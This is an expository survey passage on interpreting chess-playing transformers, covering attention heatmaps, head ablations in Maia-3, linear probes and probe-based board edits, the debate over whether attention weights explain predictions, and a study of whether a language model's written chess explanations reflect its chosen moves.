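Maia-3 takes the players' ratings as an input, so the same network can imitate a beginner or an expert. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) used this to study how the importance of attention heads changes as the ratings change, while the position and the network's weights stay the same.

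Litman worked with the version of Maia-3 that has 23 million parameters, in eight layers of 16 heads. The test moves were forks from online games in which a pawn, bishop, knight or rook attacks the king and queen at once, with 500 positions for each piece. At 19 ratings from 700 to 2500, Litman removed the output of one head at a time and measured how much the raw score of the fork changed. The average depth of the heads that matter is then

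depth = Σ (layer × effect) / Σ effect

where the effect is the size of the change and the sum covers all 128 heads. Suppose only two heads matter, one in layer 2 with an effect of 0.6 and one in layer 5 with an effect of 0.2. The depth is (1.2 + 1.0)/0.8 = 2.75. If the effect of the second head rises to 0.6, the depth becomes 3.5, even though the first head has not changed.

The depth rose with every step in rating for all four pieces. The figures below cover the positions in which the fork was the network's first choice at every rating:

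| Forking piece | Positions | Increase in depth from 700 to 2500, in layers |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 261 | 0.52 |
| Bishop | 243 | 0.55 |
| Knight | 368 | 0.88 |
| Rook | 238 | 0.52 |

The changes are consistent but small, at less than one layer out of eight. For knights, more than half of the increase comes between ratings of 700 and 1100.

A stronger player is more likely to choose a fork, so the increase in depth might only reflect the higher probability the network gives the move. Litman checked this with blunders that leave a piece open to capture. These became less likely as the rating rose, but their depth still increased by 0.21 to 0.32 layers. A second measure, which scores a move after each layer without removing any heads, also showed forks developing in later layers at higher ratings.

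The individual heads behave much like those in the two-head example. Head 8 in layer 2 had a roughly constant effect on forks by all four pieces. As the rating rose, two deeper heads, head 2 in layer 5 and head 12 in layer 7, became four to eight times as important for knight forks, and at 2500 they accounted for 30% of the total effect. A Maia-3 heatmap should therefore be labelled with the rating as well as the layer and head, because a head that matters at 2400 may contribute little at 800.

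Litman also drew attention heatmaps for these three heads. Head 8 in layer 2 seems to attend to valuable pieces that are near each other on diagonals, and its pattern varies little between positions. Removing it still changes the scores of forks, which supports the point that a head can matter even if its pattern is nearly fixed. Head 2 in layer 5 closely follows knight moves. The pattern of head 12 in layer 7 is more diffuse and harder to explain.

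These descriptions are tentative because the published heatmaps come from a single position. In earlier posts about a smaller Maia-3, Litman had to revise the account of a head that seemed to detect knight forks. The original evidence included interventions on the network as well as heatmaps, but it still gave a "spurious picture". The head also helps suppress aimless knight moves.

### How far the results apply to text models

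Square-token networks learn only from chess games and choose a move in one step. They are not language models, unlike Poupart's GPT-2, which also learned from ordinary text and writes its move as several tokens.

The movement patterns may not carry over to a model that reads plain FEN. When every square has its own token, a given knight's move always connects the same two positions in the input. In the FEN with White's queen on f3, the queen comes seven characters after the black pawn on e5, which is a knight's move away. If White also had a pawn on d4, the fourth rank would change from `8` to `3P4`, and the distance would be nine. So a head can't find knight moves from distances in the string alone. In the fixed-length format, f3 always comes 17 tokens after e5, so a text model could learn the pattern more easily.

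In tests by Monroe and colleagues, Leela-CF reached an Elo of 2374, against 2299 for the largest model of Ruoss and colleagues, and needed less than a fiftieth of the computation per move. This difference in playing strength doesn't show which kind of input is better, because both models have one token per square. They differ in training data, access to past positions and how they select a move. Ruoss and colleagues' model evaluates the result of every legal move separately.

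The check against a head's average heatmap also works for text models and is easiest with the fixed-length format. With plain FEN, a program has to project each position onto the board before averaging, so differences in how the tokenizer groups the pieces will affect the result.

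## Models that read moves instead of a board

Almost every token in a list of UCI moves names a square, so one can draw a board heatmap by adding up the weights on all the "e4" tokens and shading e4 accordingly. But each of those tokens records a past move to or from e4, not what stands there now.

### Squares in the moves and squares on the board

In a common line of the Scandinavian Defence, `e2e4 d7d5 e4d5 d8d5 b1c3 d5a5`, White's pawn captures a pawn on d5, Black's queen recaptures, White's knight attacks the queen, and the queen moves to a5. The model from *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* splits these moves into twelve tokens, which follow a token for the start of the game. The weights below are invented. The query is the last token, a5, where the model predicts the start square of White's next move.

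| Token | Event | On that square now | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| e2 | White's pawn leaves | Nothing | 0.02 |
| e4 | White's pawn arrives | Nothing | 0.05 |
| d7 | Black's pawn leaves | Nothing | 0.02 |
| d5 | Black's pawn arrives | Nothing | 0.12 |
| e4 | White's pawn leaves | Nothing | 0.03 |
| d5 | White's pawn captures | Nothing | 0.10 |
| d8 | Black's queen leaves | Nothing | 0.03 |
| d5 | Black's queen captures | Nothing | 0.15 |
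| b1 | White's knight leaves | Nothing | 0.02 |
| c3 | White's knight arrives | White's knight | 0.16 |
| d5 | Black's queen leaves | Nothing | 0.08 |
| a5 | Black's queen arrives | Black's queen | 0.12 |

(The other 0.10 is on the start-of-game token.)

Adding the weights by square name gives d5 a shade of 0.45, compared with 0.16 for c3 and 0.12 for a5. This makes d5 the darkest square on the board, although it is empty. Of the 30 pieces still in play, 28 stand on squares that no token names, so they can't receive any shade. One of these is the pawn on d2, even though d2d4 is the usual next move.

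A different alignment would follow the pieces and assign each token's weight to the square where its piece now stands. The queen's four tokens then put 0.38 on a5, and the knight's two put 0.18 on c3. The remaining 0.34 belongs to two captured pawns, so it can't be assigned to a square. The program that draws this map tracks the pieces itself, so the map is not evidence that the model represents the queen's position, even though it looks more like chess.

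Some changes to the board have no token of their own. White's kingside castling is written `e1g1`, which gives the king's start and end squares but not the rook's. The notation for an en passant capture omits the captured pawn's square.

PGN leaves out more. The same opening is `1. e4 d5 2. exd5 Qxd5 3. Nc3 Qa5`, which does not include d7, d8 or b1. But PGN has symbols that describe the board without naming a square. *The Chess Transformer* (2020), an early GPT-2 project, lists "x" for a capture, "+" for check and "#" for checkmate.

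The "+" that marks a check is redundant, since the moves already determine whether a king is in check, but Chess-GPT still depends on it. According to *Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check in ChessGPT*, if the "+" is missing, the model has almost a 40% chance of ignoring the check and predicting an illegal move. A heatmap that drops tokens without a square would therefore hide attention that matters for predicting legal moves.

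Old tokens can matter as much as recent ones. If a knight moved only once, 40 moves ago, the only record of that move is far back in the list. Toshniwal and colleagues found that their model did worse when they replaced full attention with approximations that limited its access to the game's history, even though the current position is nearly all a human player would need.

### Attention patterns in Learning Chess Blindfolded

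*Decoding Chess Mastery* (Davis and Sukthankar, 2024) studies the attention heads of Learning Chess Blindfolded, a model built by Toshniwal and colleagues. The model has the same design as the smallest GPT-2, with 144 heads, but it learned only from records of human games. It predicts the most likely next move rather than the best one, and Davis and Sukthankar report that it predicts legal moves with 97.7% accuracy.

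They ran the model on 1,000 games from Lichess and cut each game to its first 20 tokens, which cover five moves by each player. For each head, they averaged the attention weights over all the games into one 20 by 20 grid. Then they looked for regular patterns in the grids.

Without promotions, UCI tokens repeat in a cycle of four: White's start square, White's end square, Black's start square and Black's end square. The most common patterns all follow this cycle. The last column of the table applies Davis and Sukthankar's descriptions to the moment after `b1` in the Scandinavian example, when the model has to predict where White's knight goes.

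| Pattern | Heads | What the head attends to | Earlier tokens it would favour after b1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Checkers | 20 | Both squares of every earlier move by one player, either the player to move or the opponent | e2, e4, e4, d5 or d7, d5, d8, d5 |
| Columns | 7 | All start squares or all end squares, regardless of what the model has to choose next | e2, d7, e4, d8 or e4, d5, d5, d5 |
| Window Pane | 7 | In the main example, White's end squares when the model chooses an end square for White, and everything about equally the rest of the time | e4, d5 |
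| Checkers | 3 | Start squares when the model chooses a start square, end squares when it chooses an end square | e4, d5, d5, d5 |

These four patterns account for 37 of the 144 heads. Davis and Sukthankar also name four others:

- Waffle, found in one head, attends only to the current move's start square when the model chooses an end square. When it chooses a start square, the head attends equally to both players' latest end squares.
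- Backslash, found in two heads of the first layer, looks back four tokens, to the same part of the same player's previous move.
- Amorphous, found in three heads of the last layer, has no clear structure.
- Polysemantic heads combine several patterns. There are many of these, but the paper doesn't count them.

Suppose a Checkers head spreads its weight evenly over the four earlier end squares. On a board, d5 would be three times as dark as e4 because three of the four moves ended there. A chess player would probably interpret this as attention to a contested central square. In a different opening, the same head could have the same weights but shade a different part of the board.

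Alternating attention patterns appear in other models too. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) studied Othello-GPT, which reads lists of Othello moves. Some of its heads attend only to moves by the player whose turn it is, and others only to the opponent's. *RePAIR* (2026) describes a chess model that processes a series of whole positions instead of moves. Its attention also alternates, and the paper suggests this may be because some heads follow one player. The alternation therefore doesn't seem to depend on UCI notation.

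### What averaging removes

An average over games lines up tokens by their place in the list. Token 6 may be d5 in one game and f3 in the next, but the grid has only one column for both. The average can show that a head favours end squares or the opponent's moves, but not that it favours captures, queens or squares under attack, because these turn up at different places in different games.

Averaging across games can even make a head that responds to the position look like one that only follows the alternation of start and end squares. Suppose a head always puts 0.90 of its attention on the end square of the latest capture. At token 19 there are nine earlier end squares. If the latest capture falls on each of them equally often across the 1,000 games, every end square averages 0.10 and the start squares average close to zero. The grid would show the even stripes of a Columns or Checkers head,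 although in each game the head put most of its attention on a single move.

Davis and Sukthankar think the three Amorphous heads probably depend on the state of the game, because their averages are so diffuse. That may be right, but a head that spreads its attention evenly in every game would also have a diffuse average. Measuring how much each weight varies from game to game would distinguish the two cases.

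The grids also cover only the opening, so they show nothing about middlegames and endgames. A promotion adds a token for the new piece, which shifts every later start and end square by one place, so averaging over long games would blur the cycle. Cutting the games short avoids this problem.

The averages are still useful as a baseline to subtract from a single game's attention map, as with the fixed geometric patterns of square-token models. In a Checkers head, this subtraction would remove much of the shade on d5.

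Davis and Sukthankar also suggest a significant interaction between the patterned heads and the choice of move. Of the 37 patterned heads, 32 are in the first seven layers. The researchers converted each layer's vector into scores for the next token, as a logit lens does, and found that by layer 9 the scores were already close to the final ones, with a median cosine similarity of 92%. This is weak evidence for an interaction, because nobody switched off a head to see whether the scores depend on it. The move that the model finally prefers also tends to emerge in the last three layers, which contain only one of the 37 heads.

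### Recovering the board with linear probes

The attention weights don't show whether a move-sequence model keeps track of the current position. Toshniwal and colleagues test this by giving the model the moves `e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6`, adding the token f1, and checking which end square it predicts. If it predicts g1, it may not have recorded that the piece on f1 is a bishop, and if it predicts g2, it may not have recorded that White's own pawn is there.

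Another version of the model was trained on games with the piece's letter added before 15% of the moves. Given "N" after the same moves, this version should produce f3 or b1, the squares of White's knights. In 1,000 test positions 51 to 100 moves into a game, it produced a valid start square at least 99.6% of the time.

Such questions test one piece at a time. A linear probe can recover all 64 squares from the model's internal vectors. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, used probes on Chess-GPT, which reads PGN one character at a time. For each square and layer, the probe computes

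p = softmax(xW)

where x is the model's vector of 512 numbers at one token and W is a 512 by 13 matrix. The result is a probability for each of 13 possibilities: the square is empty, or it holds one of six kinds of white piece or six kinds of black piece. Training adjusts only W and leaves the chess model unchanged. Because a probe this simple can do very little calculation of its own, a high accuracy suggests that the model has already worked out the board.

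Karvonen trained the probes on 10,000 games and tested them on another 10,000. The best probe on the 16-layer model identified 99.6% of squares correctly, or about one wrong square in every four boards. Probes on a model with random weights reached 74.7%, so accuracy up to about 75% is little evidence that a model tracks the board. Many squares are empty or still hold their original piece, and a probe can guess these from how far the game has gone.

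*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) addresses this problem by leaving pieces on their starting squares out of the score. Excluding these pieces and empty squares lowered the linear probe's F1 score, which accounts for both missed pieces and false alarms, only from 0.99 to 0.98, so easy squares don't explain the high accuracy.

A probe also has to account for whose turn it is. In Othello-GPT, a linear probe that classified cells as black, white or empty reached only about 75% accuracy, while one that classified them as "mine", "yours" or "empty" reached 99.6%. Nanda and colleagues conclude that the model records discs relative to the player to move. Karvonen therefore trained one set of chess probes for White's moves and another for Black's.

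Halfway through a move, such as after the "f" in "Nf3", the board has no clear state, so *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* takes its measurements at the full stops in the PGN.

### Probe maps and attention maps

Karvonen also drew the probe outputs as heatmaps. A map for the black king, for instance, shades each of the 64 squares by the probability that the king is there. These maps look much like attention heatmaps, but they show what information the vector at one token contains rather than which tokens a head draws information from.

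In the Scandinavian example, an accurate probe map for Black's queen would be dark on a5 and pale on d5 and d8. A probe map for White's pawns would be dark on d2, a square that an attention map of the move tokens could not shade. A probe map and an attention map can differ without either being wrong. For example, a head may attend strongly to d5 because three pieces arrived there, and the resulting vector may correctly encode that d5 is now empty.

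Attention maps and probe maps also use different scales. Attention weights from one query sum to 1 over all the tokens, whereas a probe's 13 probabilities sum to 1 for each square, so a probe map for white pawns can be close to 1 on seven squares at once. Karvonen plots the logarithms of the probabilities and clips them to between −2 and 0 for a sharper picture. If the logarithms are natural, every probability below about 14% gets the same shade.

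The difference between reading moves and reading a board is clearest when games reach the same position by different routes. Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, trained a 12-layer GPT-2 on UCI moves from 94 million Lichess games and compared its vectors for different move lists that lead to the same board. Before the first layer, the cosine similarity of these vectors was only 0.04 above the average for unrelated positions. After the last layer, it was 0.70 above the average.

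The paper calls the representation path independent, which is a little strong because the vectors are similar, not identical. Vectors in the last layer may also be alike partly because the same position leads to similar predictions. Still, the result suggests that two move orders reaching the same position should give similar probe maps, even though their attention maps refer to different move sequences.

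### How moves become a board

In Othello, a disc never leaves its cell, although it can change colour. A cell is therefore occupied if its name appears in the move list or if it is one of the four central cells that start out full. Nanda and colleagues found that Othello-GPT's first-layer heads pass on this information. A probe for empty and occupied cells was 76.8% accurate before the first layer's attention and 98.9% accurate straight after it. In Othello, attention to named cells matches the current board fairly well, except for the colours.

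Chess requires more steps because the contents of a square depend on the latest event there. If a piece arrived last, the square holds that piece, and if a piece left last, the square is empty. If no token names the square, it usually holds whatever it held at the start. Castling and en passant need separate rules.

UCI also omits the kind of piece, so the model has to infer that the piece on a5 is a queen. It could trace the piece back from a5 to d5 and then to d8, where Black's queen started. But a queen may move 15 times in a game, and a model with 12 layers can't use a separate layer for each move. It must take shortcuts, such as using the shape of a move to rule out some kinds of piece. Because of the causal mask, the vector at Black's first d5 can't include White's later capture of the pawn, so a later token has to correct the old information.

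In *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations*, Mei (2025) proposes an algorithm to explain how a GPT-2-style model trained on PGN computes its linear representation of the board. Earlier work had shown that such models develop this representation, but not how they compute it. The explanation may not carry over to the model in *Learning Chess Blindfolded*, which reads moves like `d5a5` that, unlike PGN's `Qa5`, don't name the piece.

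The real procedure may also be messy. A contributor to *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* thinks it plausible that Othello-GPT uses many small rules that promote or suppress information, and that attention collects the evidence across moves. The contributor also finds it plausible that this is close to the best the model's design allows.

Even a complete account of the board representation might not explain every move. Nanda and colleagues found that late in Othello games, the correct set of legal moves often appears in an earlier layer than the correct board. This shouldn't happen if the model has to finish the board first, so it apparently computes some moves without using all 64 cells.

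### Editing the board that a probe finds

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To check for this, researchers use the probe to edit the model's internal representation of the board. Karvonen chose a piece that Chess-GPT was about to move, for example a pawn on c2, and subtracted the probe's direction for "my pawn on c2" from the residual stream, leaving the PGN text unchanged.

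If the model uses this information, its next moves after the edit should be legal on a board without the c2 pawn. In 5,000 positions, the share of moves that were legal on that board rose from 40.5% without the edit to 92.0% with it. The edit also made other pawns less distinct in the probe map.

Davis and colleagues repeated the idea on their own model with almost 500,000 edits. They measured how much of the model's probability went to tokens that could form a legal move on the edited board:

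| Edit | Probability on legal moves |
|---|---|
| None | 41% |
| Direction from a linear probe | 89% |
| Directions based on a sparse autoencoder | Barely above 41% |

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each vector as a combination of a few active features from a large set, here 12,288. Researchers hope that each feature will stand for one idea. In this model the features apparently didn't separate the pieces well enough for editing. Davis and colleagues report that 41% of these edits succeeded. That is practically the same rate as with no edit, because the model usually gives some probability to moves by other pieces.

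One example from Davis and colleagues starts with the first two moves of the Scandinavian, `e2e4 d7d5`. The model gave 75.8% of its probability to the e4 pawn capturing on d5. They then edited the model's internal board, moving Black's d-pawn back to d7 and Black's e-pawn to e5. The e4 pawn had no legal move on this board, and the model now gave 76% to moving the d2 pawn. An attention map couldn't have shown the change, since the move list still contained d5 and had no token for e5.

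A random vector of the same length changed the model's first choice in only about 1% of cases, so the probe's direction clearly matters. But this is a weak control, because a random vector probably doesn't represent anything in chess. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* tested the chess transformer of Ruoss and colleagues more strictly. Edits along a direction for pinned pieces changed the model's evaluations, but two controls, including a direction for a broader concept, made the change harder to interpret.

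Davis and colleagues also tried adding the model's own vector from six tokens later. This left only 62% of the probability on moves that were legal in the later position, and they suggest that the vector carried too much information. A simpler possible cause is that the vector came from a point where the other player was to move, since six tokens are three single moves.

Probe accuracy is another limit. In this model it peaked at 95%, in layers 6 to 8, or about three wrong squares per board. Davis and colleagues trained their probes on the last five tokens of each game, when fewer pieces are still on their starting squares, which may explain part of the gap to Karvonen's 99.6%. A probe map with three errors can still look convincing, so it needs the same check against the real position as any other heatmap.

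## Does attention explain the chosen move?

To explain why a model played c7c5, one has to identify what in the prompt led it to that move. A board heatmap does this only if the shaded squares are the ones that influenced the choice. It can fail to explain the move even when it uses the right query, head and layer and puts every weight on the right square.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. If a heatmap darkens an undefended bishop just before the model captures it, a chess player will find the heatmap a plausible explanation of the move. Whether it is also faithful depends on what happened inside the network, which the player can't see.

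Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people shouldn't judge an explanation's faithfulness by how good it looks, because anyone able to judge faithfulness would already understand the model. They also advise against using correct answers as the standard, since an explanation method has to work for a model's mistakes too. Highlighting the pieces a grandmaster would point to therefore doesn't make a heatmap more faithful.

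An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions by trusting the model when the heatmap looked sensible, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with the output.

They also treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. A method may be faithful enough for one model or kind of input but not for another.

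### Four premises

Explaining a move with a board heatmap relies on four premises:

1. The weights show where a head draws information from.
2. The information drawn from a square's token is about that square.
3. The information affects the move roughly in proportion to its weight.
4. No very different set of weights would have led to the same move.

The first is true by construction, but only for one head and one query. The second is doubtful in late layers, because each token's vector can by then contain information from other tokens.

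Most of the classic evidence on proportion and alternative weights comes from 2019 experiments on text classifiers. A typical classifier used a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that processes text word by word in both directions and produces a vector for each word. A single attention layer took a weighted sum of these vectors, and a final layer turned the sum into a prediction, such as whether a film review was positive.

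### Weight and importance

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient and how much the output changes when the word is deleted (leave-one-out). They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.37 means just over two thirds of the pairs are in the same order.

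| Task | Gradient, BiLSTM | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Gradient, simple encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative film review | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Post about hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |

The ranges cover the two classes of each task. The simple encoder in the last column processes each word separately, so a word's vector contains no information about its neighbours. In a BiLSTM, every word's vector can contain information about the whole text. Jain and Wallace suspect that this mixing causes the low correlations, because the heatmap assigns the weight of a mixed vector to a single word.

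"Attention is not Explanation" doesn't treat gradients or leave-one-out as the truth about importance. It also acknowledges that a long text has many irrelevant words, whose arbitrary ranking lowers τ. But this noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, which was on average more than 0.2 higher than the agreement between attention and leave-one-out.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) changed the attention weights directly. In one kind of model, the last attention layer combined sentences instead of words. They set the highest sentence weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed. For comparison, they did the same with the weight of a randomly chosen sentence.

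In 84% to 90% of the documents, depending on the dataset, neither removing the top sentence nor removing a random one changed the class. In 8% to 12%, only removing the top sentence changed it. Documents often repeat their topic, so one sentence may not be decisive. Removing the top sentence nearly always shifted the class probabilities more than removing a random one, but often only slightly more.

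Serrano and Smith then removed items in order of attention weight until the predicted class changed, and did the same in order of gradient. For every model whose encoder mixed information between words, the gradient order changed the class with fewer removals in at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention order did. In models without such an encoder, the attention order generally did as well as the gradient order or better.

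Both studies found that attention weights are a better guide to importance when each vector carries information only from its own token. Weights seem not to be proportional to importance partly because the vectors mix information from several tokens.

### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace also kept a trained model fixed and changed only its attention weights. For one negative film review, the original heatmap highlights the word "waste", and the model gives the review a score of 0.01, where 1 is fully positive. When they moved the weight to other words, mainly "was", the score stayed at 0.01. Jain and Wallace argue that the two words can't both be responsible for the prediction, so highlighting either one as the explanation is misleading.

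They searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing a classifier's output by no more than 0.01, and often found weights almost as different as two sets can be. Shuffling the weights at random often had little effect too, even when one word had held a large share of the attention. Hospital records of patients with diabetes were an exception: moving attention away from a few words changed the prediction, probably because those words determine it.

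Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that no trained model had produced these alternative weights, because an optimiser had chosen them separately for each text. They also argued that attention can provide an explanation even if it isn't the only one.

They first tested whether the classifiers needed attention. When they fixed every attention weight at the same value, the F1 score for sorting news articles fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, while the score for diabetes fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Where equal weights work almost as well as learned ones, it is unsurprising that other weights do too, and that result is little evidence about attention in general.

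Next they trained complete models to copy the original's predictions while using different attention weights. For film reviews, one such model scored 0.906, against 0.902 for the original. Its attention weights differed from the original's by 0.405 on average, out of a maximum of about 0.69. So models can predict equally well with quite different heatmaps, although such models were harder to find than the first study suggested.

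Finally, they gave the weights from different models to a simple network that processes each word separately. The table shows its F1 scores:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Single sentences from reviews | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
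| Model trained to use different weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped a network that had no access to context, so they contain information about which words matter. The alternative weights did much worse on three of the four tasks. These results are good evidence that the original weights are not arbitrary. They show that the weights are useful to another network, but not that they are faithful to the model they came from.

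Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible or a faithful explanation. They accept that the alternative models should worry anyone looking for a single faithful explanation.

The result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried the method for training alternative models on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, but the method failed to produce different weights. A two-class model reduces the weights of a whole review, 179 words on average, to one number, so many combinations of weights can give the same result. A chess model assigns probabilities to many possible tokens, which should leave less freedom to change the weights if all the probabilities must stay the same. Changing the weights is much easier if only the top move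 must stay the same.

The uniqueness premise is too strong to hold in general, but it matters only if someone presents a heatmap as the sole explanation of a move. The premise about proportion matters more, because without it a heatmap may highlight the wrong squares even when it is presented as a partial explanation.

### From recurrent classifiers to transformers

The figures from 2019 don't transfer to GPT-2. In the recurrent classifiers, everything the final layer received had passed through one weighted sum. In the smallest GPT-2, 144 heads and twelve feed-forward networks all add to the residual stream, so one head's weights could change completely without changing the move. Serrano and Smith say they did not test multi-head attention or self-attention, where tokens of one text attend to each other. They also warn that checking whether the top choice changes is too coarse a measure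 for language models, where almost any change might alter the next word.

The problem of mixed vectors does transfer, and it is probably worse in a transformer, where every layer mixes them further.

Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained their classifier from eight random starting points to see how much its attention weights vary by chance. Doing the same with a chess model would show whether a head that attends to e5 appears consistently across training runs or only by chance in one.

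### Large language models in 2025 and 2026

*Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) notes that researchers still disagree about using attention weights directly as explanations. Some continue to use them this way, and sometimes test the explanations. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), for example, presents attention over the sentences of a legal case as an explanation and checks how the prediction changes when the most-attended sentences are removed.

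The strongest recent evidence in favour of attention comes from Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*. Their method, AT2, gives every head a coefficient that reflects how well its weights predict the effect of removing text. The score of token i is

score(i) = Σ θₕ aₕ(i)

where aₕ(i) is the weight that head h gives the token, θₕ is the head's coefficient, and the sum covers all heads in all layers.

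To find the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran the model 32 times on each of 2,000 examples, hiding about half of the tokens at random each time. They chose the coefficients whose scores best predicted how the probability of the model's answer changed. This takes about 64,000 runs, but only once per model. Scoring a new text afterwards takes less than half the time of a single run.

Suppose head A gives the pawn on e5 a weight of 0.6 and the pawn on c7 a weight of 0.1, while head B gives them 0.1 and 0.5. The plain average is 0.35 for e5 and 0.30 for c7. If the learned coefficients are 0.2 for A and 1.0 for B, the scores become 0.22 for e5 and 0.52 for c7, which makes c7 the more important pawn even though the attention weights are the same.

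In tests on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, AT2 predicted the effects of removing text about as well as methods that need many removals for each new example. It consistently did better than simply averaging attention weights across heads, which worked especially poorly for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. An attention weight may therefore be a useful signal once someone has measured how reliable its head is.

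AT2 would still have limits in chess. It uses the same coefficients for every position, although a head may matter in some positions and not others. Like rollout, it would also give the same scores at the colon whichever letter followed.

Dangal and Shakya (2026) are more sceptical in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*. They increased the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in every head of several small language models. This raised the attention on those tokens by 16% to 24%, but GPT-2 and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters showed no reliable improvement. One of Meta's OPT models improved slightly at short distances and got slightly worse at longer ones. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes a model's processing rather than driving it.

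The intervention changed all heads at once, so helpful and harmful effects may have cancelled each other out. The increase was confirmed only for tokens five places back.

A second argument in the paper is weaker. In a memory test with names placed 80 tokens back, the OPT model ranked the right name above three others in 84% of trials, and the Llama model did so in 58.5%. The Llama model's average attention also falls more steeply with distance, which would predict its worse recall, but Dangal and Shakya present this combination as evidence against attention.

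### The case for using attention

Attention weights are part of the model's computation, whereas a separate program that explains moves in words may have no connection to how the model chose them. Each head's output is a sum of value vectors weighted by attention. If a head gives the bishop on c1 almost no weight, that token adds very little to the head's output unless its value vector is exceptionally long. A low weight is therefore fairly firm evidence that the token contributes little to that head, though the bishop can still affect the move through other heads or tokens.

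The model calculates attention weights whenever it chooses a move, so a researcher can also look through thousands of positions with little extra computation. Removing each token in turn would require another run for every token.

Attention heatmaps may be most useful for suggesting hypotheses. A heatmap can turn "something in this position affected the move" into "head 2 in layer 12 uses the pawn on e5", which is specific enough to test. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a supposedly interpretable mechanism should face the same tests as any other method, and this applies even to a mechanism built into the model.

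### The pawn on e5 and the move c7c5

In the main chess example in *Training GPT-2 on Stockfish Games*, most heads in the last layer attend strongly to Black's pawn on e5 after 1. e3 e5 2. Qf3, but the model moves the pawn on c7. Poupart doesn't claim to know why and uses the example to illustrate a limit of attention as an explanation.

The mismatch doesn't prove that the heatmap is unfaithful, because a faithful heatmap need not highlight the piece that moves. When a king steps out of check, the most important piece may be the one giving check. At least seven readings fit the heatmap, and several could be true together:

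- **The pawn on e5 encouraged the move.** A pawn on c5 joins the e5 pawn in controlling d4, so a chess player can easily supply a reason.
- **It counted against other moves.** The heads may have used the token to lower the probability of moving the e5 pawn again. Attention weights are never negative, so a heatmap looks the same whether the information favours a move or opposes it.
- **The information was about another square.** FEN lists c7 before e5, so by the last layer the vector at e5 can contain information about the pawn on c7.
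- **The weights were large but the contribution was small.** This happens if the value vectors at e5 are short.
- **The model had already settled on the move.** Earlier layers may have made "c" the most likely first letter, leaving the last layer little to change.
- **Other heads mattered more.** "Most heads" leaves room for a few that attended elsewhere and had a larger effect.
- **The position had little influence.** The model may have fallen back on a move that is common in its training games.

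The training data make the last reading credible. Of about 262,000 training games, 13,000 began with e2e3, and 4,000 of those continued with e7e5. The queen moved to f3 next in none of them. Poupart suggests that without such examples, the model probably predicts moves by their general frequency.

The configuration share doesn't help to choose between these readings, because it shows only where the weight lies and not what it did.

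On the next move of the game, White brought the bishop to c4, and the model replied with the knight from b8 to c6, which allowed checkmate by the queen. Poupart describes the model as focusing on pieces that would develop its position, such as this knight. That description fits the move, which makes it a more plausible explanation than the attention on e5, but nobody tested either one. The better fit doesn't show that the explanation is more faithful to how the model chose its move.

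If the model samples its moves at random, exactly the same heatmap at the colon could have come before a different move, such as pushing the e5 pawn to e4 to attack the queen. Most people would then probably have taken the dark e5 square as a good explanation.

### Written explanations of chess moves

Language models can also explain their moves in words. *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (Parfenova, 2026) provides a second case in which a plausible explanation may not match how the model chose its move, though the study does not test attention.

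Parfenova asked GPT-4.1-mini to choose and explain moves in 200 endgame puzzles. Parfenova then masked direct mentions of the move in each explanation and asked another model, the decoder, to identify the move from the position and the masked explanation. If the explanation contains the reasons for the move, the decoder should do better with it than with the position alone.

On a set of 50 puzzles, the decoders' first guesses matched GPT-4.1-mini's move this often:

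| Input to the decoder | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Position and masked explanation | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Position and an explanation from another puzzle | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Position and unmasked explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |

The unmasked text mostly revealed the answer. The masked text helped so little that the difference could be due to chance. The values in the first three rows are low partly because the decoders often failed to return a usable move.

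When GPT-4.1-mini decoded its own masked explanations on the full set, it recovered 38% to 40% of its moves. This could be because the explanations are faithful or because the model produces the same move again when given the same position. The position-only test could separate these possibilities, but it included only the other two decoders.

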